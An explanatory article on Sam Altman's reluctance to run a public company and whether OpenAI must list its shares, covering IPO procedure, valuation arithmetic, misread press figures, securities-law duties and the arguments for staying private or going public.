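# Sam Altman's reluctance to run a public company, and whether OpenAI must list its shares

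## What Altman said, and where the reported valuations came from

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is private. Its shares belong to the nonprofit that controls it, to investors it has chosen and to its staff, and nobody can buy them on a stock exchange. In a podcast published on 18 December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "0%" excited about running a public company, whose shares anyone can buy on an exchange and which must publish regular reports. He also gave two reasons why OpenAI would probably become one. The company filed a confidential draft for a public share sale in June 2026 but had not listed as of early December 2026.

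OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, whose returns were capped. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025), the Foundation received 26% of the shares and a right to more if the company hits certain milestones. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, held about 27%. Annualized revenue was heading for about $20 billion, and losses were growing too.

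### From confidential filing to first trade

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. In the United States a company may not sell shares at all unless it registers the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, or qualifies for an exemption. Private companies use the exemptions when they hold a funding round, which is a sale of new shares to chosen investors. An IPO needs registration. Staff of the regulator describe the procedure in the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* and the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), and for a large company it runs roughly like this:

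1. The company drafts a registration statement, normally on a form called the S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which covers the business, its risks, its managers, its plans for the money and three years of audited accounts.
2. The company may submit the draft confidentially. SEC staff look for unclear or missing information and for conflicts with the accounting rules, and the company revises the text. The staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment.
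3. At least 15 days before the road show, a series of presentations to large investors, the company must publish the registration statement along with the earlier drafts. Outsiders now see the accounts for the first time.
4. The underwriters, the investment banks that manage the sale, ask their clients how many shares they would take and at what price.
5. SEC staff declare the registration statement "effective". The company settles the price, on the banks' advice, and sells the shares.
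6. Trading opens. Founders, employees and early investors have often agreed not to sell for a while, typically 180 days, so in the first months the shares on the market are mostly the ones the company sold in the IPO.

A company that files confidentially to go public can cancel at any time before it sells shares, so the filing is a serious preparation but not a commitment. After the sale, the company must publish quarterly and annual financial statements.

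According to the law firm Linklaters, a 2012 law let only "emerging growth companies" file confidentially, and SEC staff extended the option to all companies in 2017. An emerging growth company must have revenue below $1.235 billion. OpenAI's revenue was far above that by 2025, so it could file confidentially only because of the 2017 change.

### How a valuation is computed

A valuation is the price per share in a deal multiplied by all the shares the company has. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and investors agree to buy 25 million new ones at $8 each, for $200 million. Before their money arrives, the company is worth $800 million on paper, its "pre-money" valuation. Afterward it has 125 million shares, which at $8 each gives a "post-money" valuation of $1 billion. The difference between the two is the new cash. The investors paid $200 million for a fifth of the company, and the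 post-money valuation applies their price to the other four fifths as well.

*Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO of a public* (Rogelberg, 2025) gave the Foundation's stake as $130 billion, a figure that often appears in articles about OpenAI. It comes from the same calculation, taking 26% of $500 billion, the valuation at which investors bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

The arithmetic is the same in an IPO, but the company and its banks negotiate the offering price, and trading sets the price after that. SEC staff warn in their bulletin that the offering price "may bear little relationship to the trading price". Any figure for an IPO a year or more away is therefore a guess about a price that nobody has negotiated yet.

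### The exchange on the podcast

Alex Kantrowitz, the technology journalist who hosts the *Big Technology Podcast*, interviewed Altman at OpenAI's headquarters on 16 December 2025 and released the episode, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025), two days later. Kantrowitz described how Google had just released a strong new model, Gemini 3, and Altman had responded with an internal "code red", an order to put other projects aside and improve OpenAI's own products.

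Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might go public in 2026. "I don't know," Altman said, in the reply that the technology site Futurism quoted. The fullest account of the rest is in Benzinga's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says '0%' Chance He's Excited To Be A Public*. Would Altman list the company before a need for funds forced him to? He said there were "a whole bunch of things at play". He thought it was "cool" that public markets "get to participate in value creation", and he remarked that OpenAI would be "very late to go public" next to any earlier company. Being private was "wonderful". But OpenAI needed "lots of capital", and it was going to "cross all of the sort of shareholder limits and stuff at some point". (US law makes a private company report like a public one once it has too many registered owners.)

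Altman said, "Am I excited to be a public company CEO? 0%." He was in some ways excited for OpenAI to be a public company, but in other ways he thought it would be "really annoying".

Altman did not say what would annoy him, but reporters made sensible guesses. Benzinga supposed that he meant earnings calls, filings and shareholder scrutiny, and Rogelberg mentioned tighter regulation and founders' loss of influence.

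Altman was more forthcoming about capital. Kantrowitz (2025), in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, asked him how OpenAI would meet $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments on revenue of around $20 billion, which is 70 years of sales at the 2025 rate. Altman replied that revenue was growing exponentially and that there were "checkpoints along the way" at which the company could adjust. He also said that sales roughly followed OpenAI's computing power, so doubling its compute would double its revenue, and that the company would be profitable far sooner if it were not raising its training costs so much. If he is right, OpenAI needs outside money because it is growing, and will need it for as long as it chooses to grow this fast. That money would not necessarily have to come from the stock market. In the same interview, Altman defended borrowing to build data centres and said he expected "other kinds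 of financial instruments" to appear.

These remarks were consistent with Altman's earlier ones. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, he called an IPO "the most likely path for us", citing the company's capital needs. Fortune (2025) reported that a few days later, on another podcast, he said "I assume it will happen someday" and added that he had no date in mind. It also noted that he sometimes wished OpenAI were already public. In December he added the point about shareholder limits and the blunt remark about the job.

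### Different readings of the same words

Altman spoke in December 2025, although much of the coverage is dated January 2026. Rogelberg's article appeared the day after the episode, but several outlets picked up the quotation two or three weeks later. Benzinga's January article mentions "a December episode", while *'Not Excited To Be A Public Company CEO'* (Mukesh, 2026), dated 7 January, mentions only a "recent podcast appearance". Rogelberg (2026) republished the quotation on 19 June 2026, after OpenAI's confidential filing.

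The writers also disagreed about what he had meant. Kantrowitz, who was in the room, took him to mean that "OpenAI is not going public in 2026." In Mukesh's headline, Altman was hinting at an IPO in 2026. The Indian trade site afaqs ran the headline *Sam Altman offers no clarity on OpenAI IPO, says he's "0% excited"*.

On the listing date, afaqs was closest to Altman's words. Asked directly about 2026, Altman said that he did not know. Kantrowitz may have heard something in Altman's tone, and he turned out to be right, since OpenAI later ruled out a listing that year. But he inferred "not in 2026" from Altman's lack of enthusiasm, and chief executives often do things they are not enthusiastic about. The opposite reading, that OpenAI would list in 2026, has less support. Mukesh's own article puts a possible filing in late 2026 and the listing in 2027, so its headline may have confused the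 two.

A bigger distortion concerns Altman's future. Mukesh reported that he had "zero percent" interest in remaining as CEO if OpenAI went public. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman says he has 'zero interest' in being a public company* (2026) made a milder version of this error, turning a lack of excitement into a lack of interest and then into "no desire" to lead a listed company. Altman had talked about how he would feel in the role, but did not say whether he would stay or leave.

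Storyboard18 also reported that Altman thought a listing "may be unavoidable", and Kantrowitz had put "The Inevitable IPO" in the headline of his first piece. This reading has more support. "We will be very late to go public" implies that the company will eventually do so, which fits what Altman had said in October and November. But Altman, who perhaps has the most say in the matter, was making a forecast, and his two reasons do not quite show that a listing is necessary. A need for capital would force OpenAI to list only if private investors and lenders stopped supplying enough of it. Crossing the shareholder limits would require OpenAI to publish reports, which it could do without selling shares to the public.

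### Two figures for two deals

Many of the same articles said OpenAI was heading for an IPO at a value between $830 billion and $1 trillion. Neither number came from Altman, who would not discuss fundraising or valuation on the podcast.

Reuters reported the older figure on 30 October 2025. Citing three people familiar with the matter, it said OpenAI was preparing for an IPO that could value the company at up to $1 trillion. In preliminary discussions, OpenAI had looked at raising $60 billion at the low end, which would mean selling about 6% of the company at that valuation. It was considering filing in the second half of 2026. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told associates that the company was aiming to list in 2027, while some advisers thought late 2026 was possible. The sources cautioned that the figures and timing could change, and an OpenAI spokesperson said an IPO was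 "not our focus".

The $830 billion figure comes from a different transaction. On 17 December, the day after the interview was recorded, The Information reported preliminary talks with investors about raising tens of billions of dollars, perhaps as much as $100 billion, at a valuation of around $750 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Mulls Funding at $750 Billion Value, Information Says* (2025) relayed the report that evening, and OpenAI declined to comment. The afaqs article says Altman declined to confirm this same report to Kantrowitz, which is very unlikely because the report came out after the interview was recorded. On 18 December, the day the podcast was released, *The Wall Street Journal* reported what appear to be the same talks, with a higher valuation. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Chases $100B War Chest At $830B Valuation To Fuel Costly AI* summarised the Journal's story, saying that OpenAI wanted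 up to $100 billion in a round that could value it at as much as $830 billion "if completed in full" and might close by the end of March 2026 at the earliest.

This was a private funding round, in which the public had no part. Çıtak (2025), in *OpenAI seeks $100B funding at $830B valuation*, called it one of the largest private fundraising efforts in the history of technology, and the expected investments support that description. Sherwood News later listed them as $30 billion from SoftBank, up to $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and a few billion from Microsoft.

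In covering the podcast, Rogelberg wrote that OpenAI was laying the groundwork for an IPO, cited the *Journal*'s $830 billion in the same sentence, and then gave Reuters' $1 trillion as the "more lofty estimate". Rogelberg attributed both numbers, but a reader would naturally take them as low and high estimates of the same thing. By January, Storyboard18 and Mukesh were both giving OpenAI's value as somewhere between the two figures. The headline of Benzinga's *Sam Altman Weighs An $830B–$1T IPO And Admits Running A Public Company* applied the range to the IPO and described Altman as weighing it.

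The reported valuations don't form a range, because they were estimates of two different prices. The $830 billion was what a handful of large investors might pay within a few months, and the other figure was what the public might pay a year or two later. Both could turn out to be correct. Reading the $830 billion as an IPO estimate would also imply that expectations for the IPO fell by $170 billion between October and December, and neither report suggests that.

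The $830 billion included the new cash, so it depended on how much OpenAI raised. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026) reported that the total could exceed $850 billion, up from the $830 billion first expected. The pre-money valuation was still $730 billion. Adding $100 billion of new money gives $830 billion, and adding more than $120 billion gives more than $850 billion. The increase of at least $20 billion therefore came from the larger round, with no change in the price per share.

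## The case for staying private

Altman's oldest objection to an IPO is that it would give OpenAI owners it had not chosen. Since 2023 he has argued that a company building very powerful AI may one day have to act against its owners' financial interest. That would be harder with public shareholders.

### "Very strange" decisions

Altman held a version of this view while OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. In 2017 he said, "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's protest against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the remark.

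At an event in Abu Dhabi on 6 June 2023, Altman said that once OpenAI developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the company was "likely to make some decisions that public market investors would view very strangely", according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Is Staying Private So It Can Make ‘Strange’ Decisions* (2023). He owned no shares and liked being "non-conflicted" because he thought there was a "non-trivial" chance he would have to make such a decision. Mukherjee's *OpenAI CEO has no IPO plan due to ‘strange’ company structure*, a Reuters report on the same event, quotes a blunter reason: "I don't want to be sued by … public market, Wall Street etc".

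Bloomberg reported that "public market investors" would find the decisions strange, while Reuters reported that "most investors" would. If Reuters is right, the objection also applies to the private investors OpenAI already had.

Bloomberg reported no example of a very strange decision, but it is easy to think of candidates. OpenAI might stop training a model that was on course to earn a great deal, or keep a finished one off the market. Spelled out, the argument for staying private is roughly this:

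- The decision would cost shareholders money, perhaps a lot, and most of the benefit would go to people who own no shares.
- The company might have to decide fast, and might be unable to explain itself fully, for instance because the explanation would tell attackers about a weakness.
- Public shareholders can sell within minutes. If many do, the price falls, staff who are paid partly in shares lose money, and new capital becomes more expensive.
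- Managers know all this beforehand, so they may put the decision off or never seriously consider it, even if no shareholder has complained.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, which is hard to check from outside. But economists have tried to measure whether listed companies give up long-term investment to please shareholders.

Staying private leaves OpenAI free to list later, whereas a listed company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can't easily go private again, because somebody would have to buy out the public shareholders. When OpenAI announced its confidential filing, it said that a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO*).

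A private company can also turn investors away, while a listed company has no say in who buys its shares. Altman said in May 2025 that plenty of investors thought OpenAI was a great business but did not care about its mission, and that he was "happy not to have their money". As Fortune (2025) reported, he conceded that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company".

By September 2026, OpenAI had paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards, and Altman was arguing that it must be willing to pause, slow down or withhold its most powerful systems until it could make a convincing case that they were safe, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The Indian news site ThePrint had reported in August that some of OpenAI's biggest ambitions were on hold, and that its annualized revenue was roughly $40 billion, while its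 rival Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. If OpenAI had been listed, it would have had to defend a slowdown to shareholders who could see a competitor pulling ahead.

Altman made the latest version of this argument in the interview in which he ruled out a 2026 listing. He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to pause or stop development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*).

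In Abu Dhabi in 2023, Altman said he did not want to list OpenAI because it might make strange decisions. In 2026 he gave the same possibility as the reason for OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure", in which a nonprofit controls the business, and he expected to keep that structure after an IPO. If nonprofit control is enough to protect such decisions, OpenAI does not need to stay private to make them.

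### What the law asks of a public company's chief executive

Federal law supplies several candidates for what Altman expected to be "really annoying", and some of them fall on the chief executive personally.

A listed company must file an audited annual report and three unaudited quarterly reports, which are due within 40 or 45 days of the quarter's end. It must also file a short notice, Form 8-K, within four business days of certain events, such as a senior officer's departure or the end of a major contract. Most large companies also hold a quarterly call with analysts, though the law doesn't require it.

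The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls over financial reporting. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the violation is willful. OpenAI buys chips and computing power from companies that are also its shareholders, so its accounts would probably need more explanation than most.

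Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), in force since 2000, stops executives from giving important news to favoured investors first. If a senior official deliberately tells a fund manager material information that is not yet public, the company must tell everyone at the same time. If the official reveals it by accident, the company has about a day to make it public. The rule does not apply to disclosures to investors who have agreed to keep the information confidential.

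Stricter limits apply around an offering, when a company may not stir up demand for its shares outside the channels the law allows. Google's founders gave *Playboy* an interview that appeared just before the company's 2004 IPO, and Google ended up adding the text to its prospectus. Altman gives a lot of interviews, and in one that *Vanity Fair* published in October 2026, he said that patient investors in OpenAI would be happy over time (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). Securities lawyers would probably discourage such a remark in the weeks before a share sale.

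Another reason to stay private is the risk of lawsuits, which Altman mentioned in 2023. People who buy shares in an IPO can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The chief executive, who signs that document, has to show that he took reasonable care. People who buy later must prove intent or recklessness, but they can usually sue as a group, because courts presume that investors relied on a market price that the falsehood had distorted.

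A listing would also make it easier to sue over the kind of decision Altman had in mind. OpenAI is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its shareholders can sue if they think the directors have balanced profit and public purpose badly. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth about $17 billion at the valuation of about $850 billion reported in February 2026. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. Such suits would still be hard to win, because Delaware protects directors who had no personal interest in the decision, informed themselves, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve.

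### The plan for half-yearly reports

The reporting burden on public companies may shrink. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) to let them replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S. Companies could still choose to report quarterly. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the plan part of his "Make IPOs Great Again" agenda in his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026).

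The SEC's plan for optional semiannual reporting would change how often a company reports and very little else. The semiannual form would require the same types of disclosure as the quarterly one, according to *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026).

The proposal has also met heavy opposition. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, counted more than 170,000 original comment letters by 8 August and found that 99.5% opposed the change, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. A group of Wharton professors argued that the proposal overstated the benefits and understated the harms, in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (24 November 2026).

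The rule was still a proposal at that point, and the commissioners must vote again before it can take effect. SEC rules have taken about 18 months on average to go from proposal to adoption (Bloomberg, 2026), which would put adoption in November 2027. Atkins has promised to move faster. Even so, an OpenAI that listed in the first half of 2027 would probably start with quarterly reports.

### A pause in training at a listed OpenAI

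Suppose OpenAI has been listed for a few years. On 15 March, shortly after its annual report, managers stop training the next flagship model because of a worrying test result. They don't know how long the pause will last and would rather not announce it.

1. On 15 March they can stay silent. US law has no general duty to publish important news at once, and a training pause is not one of the events that require a Form 8-K. The company would have to file one within four business days if it ended a major data-centre contract because of the pause, or if it concluded that a material cyberattack lay behind the problem. The stock exchanges have their own rules telling companies to release market-moving news promptly, but these allow for some delay.
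2. While the pause is secret and material, executives who know of it may not trade the shares, and the company may not sell new ones to investors who don't know. A company that needs as much capital as OpenAI would feel that second restriction. Nor could the chief financial officer privately warn one large fund that the model will be late, unless the fund had agreed to keep the news confidential.
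3. In April a journalist asks about the model. Altman may decline to comment. He may not say that training is on schedule, or repeat a launch date that he knows the company will miss.
4. The quarterly report is due by 10 May. It must describe known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's results. A long delay to the flagship model would almost certainly qualify, and Altman would have to certify the report. With half-yearly reporting and the same 40-day deadline, the date would be 9 August.
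5. If the share price then drops, lawyers for shareholders compare everything the company said after 15 March with what its executives knew.

Whether a listed company must disclose an event depends largely on whether the event is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. A listed company might never have to disclose a pause that short if it had little effect on launch dates or revenue. The company would be more likely to have to disclose an indefinite halt to its main product.

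As a private company, OpenAI can tell its large investors about the pause in confidence, or tell nobody until it next sells shares, when the law against securities fraud applies to it too. A listing would therefore take away some of its control over timing. But securities law doesn't forbid the pause in the example or make the company justify it before acting. Disclosure duties govern what executives say about a decision and when they say it. A listing would change the decision itself only if managers feared the fall in the share price, or the lawsuits, enough to keep training.

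### Pressure from private owners

OpenAI's private investors expect returns too, and they have already shown that they can influence the company without votes. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, whose members the investors had no say in choosing, fired Altman. Fortune (2023) reported two days later that investors wanted him back, and that OpenAI might not survive without Microsoft's support. By the next day, according to Fortune (2023), more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back within days, and most of the board left.

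OpenAI's board had complete legal freedom to act against its investors' wishes, but its decision to fire Altman was reversed within a week. A defender of the private model could say, perhaps rightly, that this was a fight over who should lead the company, and that staff and investors might accept a safety pause from a leader they trusted. But most of the pressure on the board came from employees and the company's main supplier of computing power, and OpenAI will depend on such people whether or not it lists.

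Private investors also wanted Altman to hold a stake in OpenAI. In September 2024, he and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff that investors were worried he had none, as Fortune (2024) reported. In 2023, he had presented his lack of a stake as a safeguard. By October 2026 he regretted it, telling *Vanity Fair* that it was "weirdly, this big trust-destroying thing to not have equity".

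A better argument for staying private is that private investors are few, OpenAI can choose them, and they can't all sell quickly. This is true, though OpenAI will probably become less selective as it raises larger sums, because few investors can help fund a $100 billion round.

### Altman's second thoughts, and Zuckerberg's

Altman has said that a listing occasionally appeals to him. On a podcast in November 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner, whose firm owns OpenAI shares, asked him how OpenAI's revenue could cover its infrastructure commitments. "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer," Altman replied. He then said that one of the "rare times" he liked the idea of a listing was when people wrote that OpenAI was about to go out of business. They could short the stock, he said, and "I would love to see them get burned on that" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman sometimes wishes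 OpenAI were public*). Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they lose money if the price rises.

The remark was an irritated aside and is weak evidence, but it fits poorly with the case for staying private, which depends on a chief executive who can ignore the share price. A costly safety pause would lower that price, and short sellers would profit.

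Eleven months later Altman sounded more detached. When *Vanity Fair* asked what would happen if a listed OpenAI missed its profit targets and the stock fell, he said, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." Dina reports that he also expected the shares to be volatile, and said OpenAI was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could. If he means it, the main danger he described in 2023 is smaller than he thought then. But OpenAI had no share price when he said this, so his detachment was untested.

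Mark Zuckerberg had a similar change of mind after Facebook went public. He had kept the company private for as long as he could, and after its IPO in May 2012 the shares fell from $38 to below $18 within four months. Yet at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in September 2013, he said he had been too afraid of going public, and that the preparation had made Facebook a better-run company. By then the price had recovered to above $38, which must have made this easier to say. Zuckerberg also controlled more than half of the votes, so shareholders could not remove him. Altman has no such protection, and OpenAI's board briefly removed him in 2023, which suggests he has more reason to worry about who appoints its members.

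### Whether Altman would hand over the job

Altman might let someone else run a public OpenAI, since he is "0%" excited about the job. In his best-known remark about handing over the role, he told the economist Tyler Cowen in November 2025 that it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. That is more an ambition for the technology than a succession plan, and he did not link it to an IPO. In the *Vanity Fair* interview he described his role as the most interesting and impactful job in the world, which does not suggest that he is preparing to leave.

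Altman could delegate many of the tedious parts of running a public company and remain chief executive. A chief financial officer can run the calls with analysts and meet the large shareholders, and lawyers can draft the filings. The Sarbanes-Oxley certification is harder to delegate because the chief executive has to sign it.

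## The case for going public

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has made the fullest public case for a listing. In an April 2026 interview included in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), she said it was "good to be able to tap the public markets", which were much bigger than the private ones. She also spoke of the "credentializing moment of being a public company". In August she played down an IPO to staff, calling it "a milestone, another fundraise" (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

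OpenAI's other leaders have mostly predicted a listing rather than argued for one. In autumn 2025 Altman called it the most likely path, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted him as saying, "I just assume it's where things will eventually go." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told a conference on 4 November 2026 that he believed the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

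Outside analysts tend to argue that OpenAI needs the money. Axios' *OpenAI's future IPO frenzy* (2025) suggested that OpenAI's spending plans could make an IPO unavoidable. It quoted Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson, who said OpenAI needed capital "desperately" to grow large enough to compete with Google and Meta. According to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI filed its confidential S-1*, Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm EMARKETER, called June 2026 a "precarious moment" for OpenAI because he thought it was about to lose its early leads among consumers and businesses. If Elliott is right, OpenAI has a reason to raise money soon, though not necessarily through an IPO.

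### A larger pool of money

Index funds and many pension funds rarely buy private shares, so Friar is right that the public market is bigger. But OpenAI raised $122 billion in a private round that closed in March 2026, more than any company has raised in an IPO. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, set the IPO record that June with $75 billion. That was more than all US IPOs of the previous two years raised combined, according to EMARKETER's *IPOs test investor appetite for unprofitable AI giants* (2026).

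The financial advantage of a listing would come mostly after the IPO. A listed company can sell more shares at short notice, and it can borrow in more ways. "At our scale, raising equity forever doesn't make any sense," Friar said in Business Today's *OpenAI IPO strategy to include retail investors, says CFO Sarah Friar* (2026). Selling new shares reduces the existing owners' fraction of the company, whereas borrowing requires interest payments but gives the lender no ownership. Friar expected a listing to give OpenAI access to convertible debt and investment-grade loans.

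A convertible bond is a loan that the lender may swap for shares at a fixed price, perhaps 30% above the current one. The lender can swap if the shares rise above that price, and otherwise gets the money back with interest. In exchange for this right, the lender accepts a lower interest rate. Lenders can value the right much more easily when the shares trade every day, and many of them reduce their risk by shorting the stock, which is hardly possible with a private company.

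An IPO may not be enough to earn OpenAI an investment-grade rating, because the rating depends on whether the borrower can repay, and OpenAI would still be losing money right after listing. Luria doubts that debt is the right way to pay for AI, although he expects OpenAI to use a lot of it. He calls AI a "speculative investment" that companies should fund with cash, since a borrower must repay even if demand falls short. His advice seems sounder than Friar's for a company with OpenAI's losses. But it supports selling shares in general, which OpenAI can do privately.

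Amazon has promised OpenAI a further $35 billion if it meets certain conditions, "such as an IPO before the end of 2028", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). That gives OpenAI a strong incentive to list by then. But in September Altman said that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given the concerns about safety, and that the company felt no pressure to do so, Estrada reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026).

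### Shares that people can sell and spend

A listing would let employees and early investors sell their shares on an exchange once any lock-up period had ended. OpenAI already offers staff an alternative called a tender, in which it arranges for them to sell shares to investors at a set price. Current and former employees sold shares this way in October 2025. In *OpenAI*, an analyst note from the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) describes a plan for another tender at a valuation of $852 billion and concludes that the tender relieves the usual pressure to go public.

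That is probably true for employees, but the biggest holders have a harder problem. Microsoft's stake was worth about $200 billion at the March 2026 price, and OpenAI could hardly find private buyers for much of it. Venture capital funds are also supposed to return their clients' money after a set period, usually about ten years. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, so some of its first backers will reach that point around the end of the decade and will want a way to sell.

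Listed shares are also easier to use as payment for acquisitions. OpenAI can already use private shares this way. In 2025 it agreed to buy io, the device startup co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. But sellers who accept private shares have to trust a valuation that no market has tested, then wait for a chance to sell. With listed shares, they can see the price and usually sell within months, so they may accept fewer shares.

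A listing would also help with pay. US employees generally owe income tax on shares when the shares become fully theirs, and at a private company they may be unable to sell any to cover the bill. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes this problem more pressing for OpenAI, because researchers with offers from both companies can now compare a share that has a market price with one that doesn't.

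### Accounts that outsiders can check

"At that point, people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you," Friar told the Associated Press. She presented this scrutiny as an advantage, and it clearly would be one for people outside OpenAI, who know the company's finances mostly from leaks that are hard to reconcile. Rolfes gives revenue of $13.1 billion for 2025, a cash burn of $8 billion and an operating loss of about $21 billion. Rogelberg noted that the writer Ed Zitron reported a net loss of $38.5 billion for the same year.

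All three measures of loss could be correct. Cash burn counts the money that went out. An operating loss also includes costs that use no cash, such as shares given to staff, and a net loss can include changes in the value of a company's financial obligations. But someone trying to judge how long OpenAI's money will last can't see how the $8 billion relates to the $38.5 billion. The accounts in a prospectus would show this.

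Rolfes expects a prospectus to settle two more questions. The first is how much of OpenAI's planned spending on computing power is binding, since some contracts may oblige it to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. Nobody outside OpenAI knows, and the answer matters to the companies borrowing money to build data centres for it. The second is how OpenAI compares with Anthropic. In July 2026 Anthropic's headline revenue was a gross figure and OpenAI's was net of deductions, so Anthropic's lead in annualized revenue may be smaller than it looks.

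OpenAI could publish audited accounts now without selling any shares. It is understandably reluctant to do so. Rolfes thinks its filing remains confidential because the numbers cannot yet support a $1 trillion valuation. A listing would require OpenAI to keep publishing when the figures turn bad, whereas a company that publishes voluntarily can stop.

### A slice for small investors

Altman said it was "cool" that public markets share in the value a company creates, and Friar has since offered something like a plan for this. She told CNBC in April 2026 that OpenAI would "for sure" reserve part of its IPO for individual investors, according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI plans retail IPO share allocation, CFO says* (2026). She argued that AI companies needed to earn trust and that "it has to be that everyone partakes".

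She gave no percentage. Individuals typically get 5% to 10% of the shares in an IPO, and Musk was planning to give them as much as 30% in SpaceX's, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. If OpenAI raised $60 billion, the low end of the preliminary discussions in 2025, individuals would typically get $3 billion to $6 billion of the shares. At 30%, they would get $18 billion, which is still less than 2% of a company worth $1 trillion.

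Anyone can buy shares once trading opens, so the reserved shares matter mainly because they are sold at the offering price. SpaceX sold its shares at $135, and Rolfes reports that they closed at $160.95 on the first day, a 19% gain for people who got shares in the offering. Within three trading days the price reached $225.64. Anyone who bought at that price had lost more than a third of their money by the low on 23 June.

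### How much growth is left

Altman's remark that OpenAI would be "very late to go public" weakens his own argument about sharing the gains. OpenAI would be very large compared with earlier technology companies when they listed, though not especially old. Microsoft was also about 11 when it listed, and SpaceX was 24. Nobody has set an IPO price, so the table assumes a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is between the $1 trillion that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for in mid-2026 and the more than $1.4 trillion that Kitson gives for a private round under discussion in November.

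| Company | Age at listing | Value at the offer price | Growth from there to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (1997) | about 3 years | $0.44 billion | about 2,300-fold |
| Google (2004) | about 6 years | $23 billion | about 43-fold |
| Facebook (2012) | about 8 years | $104 billion | about 10-fold |
| OpenAI (if 2027) | about 11 years | $1.25 trillion (assumed) | already above it |

Inflation explains little of this, since US prices have only about doubled since 1997. Public shareholders owned part of Amazon, Google and Facebook during almost all of their growth to $1 trillion. Private investors would have had all of OpenAI's growth to that value. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the company's valuation as $157 billion in a 2024 funding round, and by March 2026 it was more than five times as high. The gain per share was smaller because OpenAI issued new shares during that period.

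If OpenAI issued no more shares, it would have to be worth $2.5 trillion for a new buyer at $1.25 trillion to double their money. But it will surely issue more to pay staff and raise capital. If the number of shares grew by 3% a year, OpenAI would have to be worth about $2.9 trillion (2 × $1.25 trillion × 1.03⁵) for the buyer to double their money in five years. SpaceX was worth a little over $2.5 trillion at the end of its first week of trading, when it had just overtaken Amazon. To match Facebook's tenfold growth, OpenAI would have to reach $12.5 trillion.

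Doubling is still possible on OpenAI's own forecasts. Rolfes values a mature technology platform at 15 times annual revenue. At that multiple, a $2.5 trillion company needs about $167 billion in revenue. That is roughly four times OpenAI's annualized revenue in August 2026 and about 60% of its 2030 target of more than $280 billion. But most large companies are valued at lower multiples. At eight times revenue, OpenAI would be worth just over $2.2 trillion even with $280 billion in revenue. Doubling is also not a spectacular return, since an investment growing at 10% a year, roughly the long-run average for US shares, doubles in a little over seven years.

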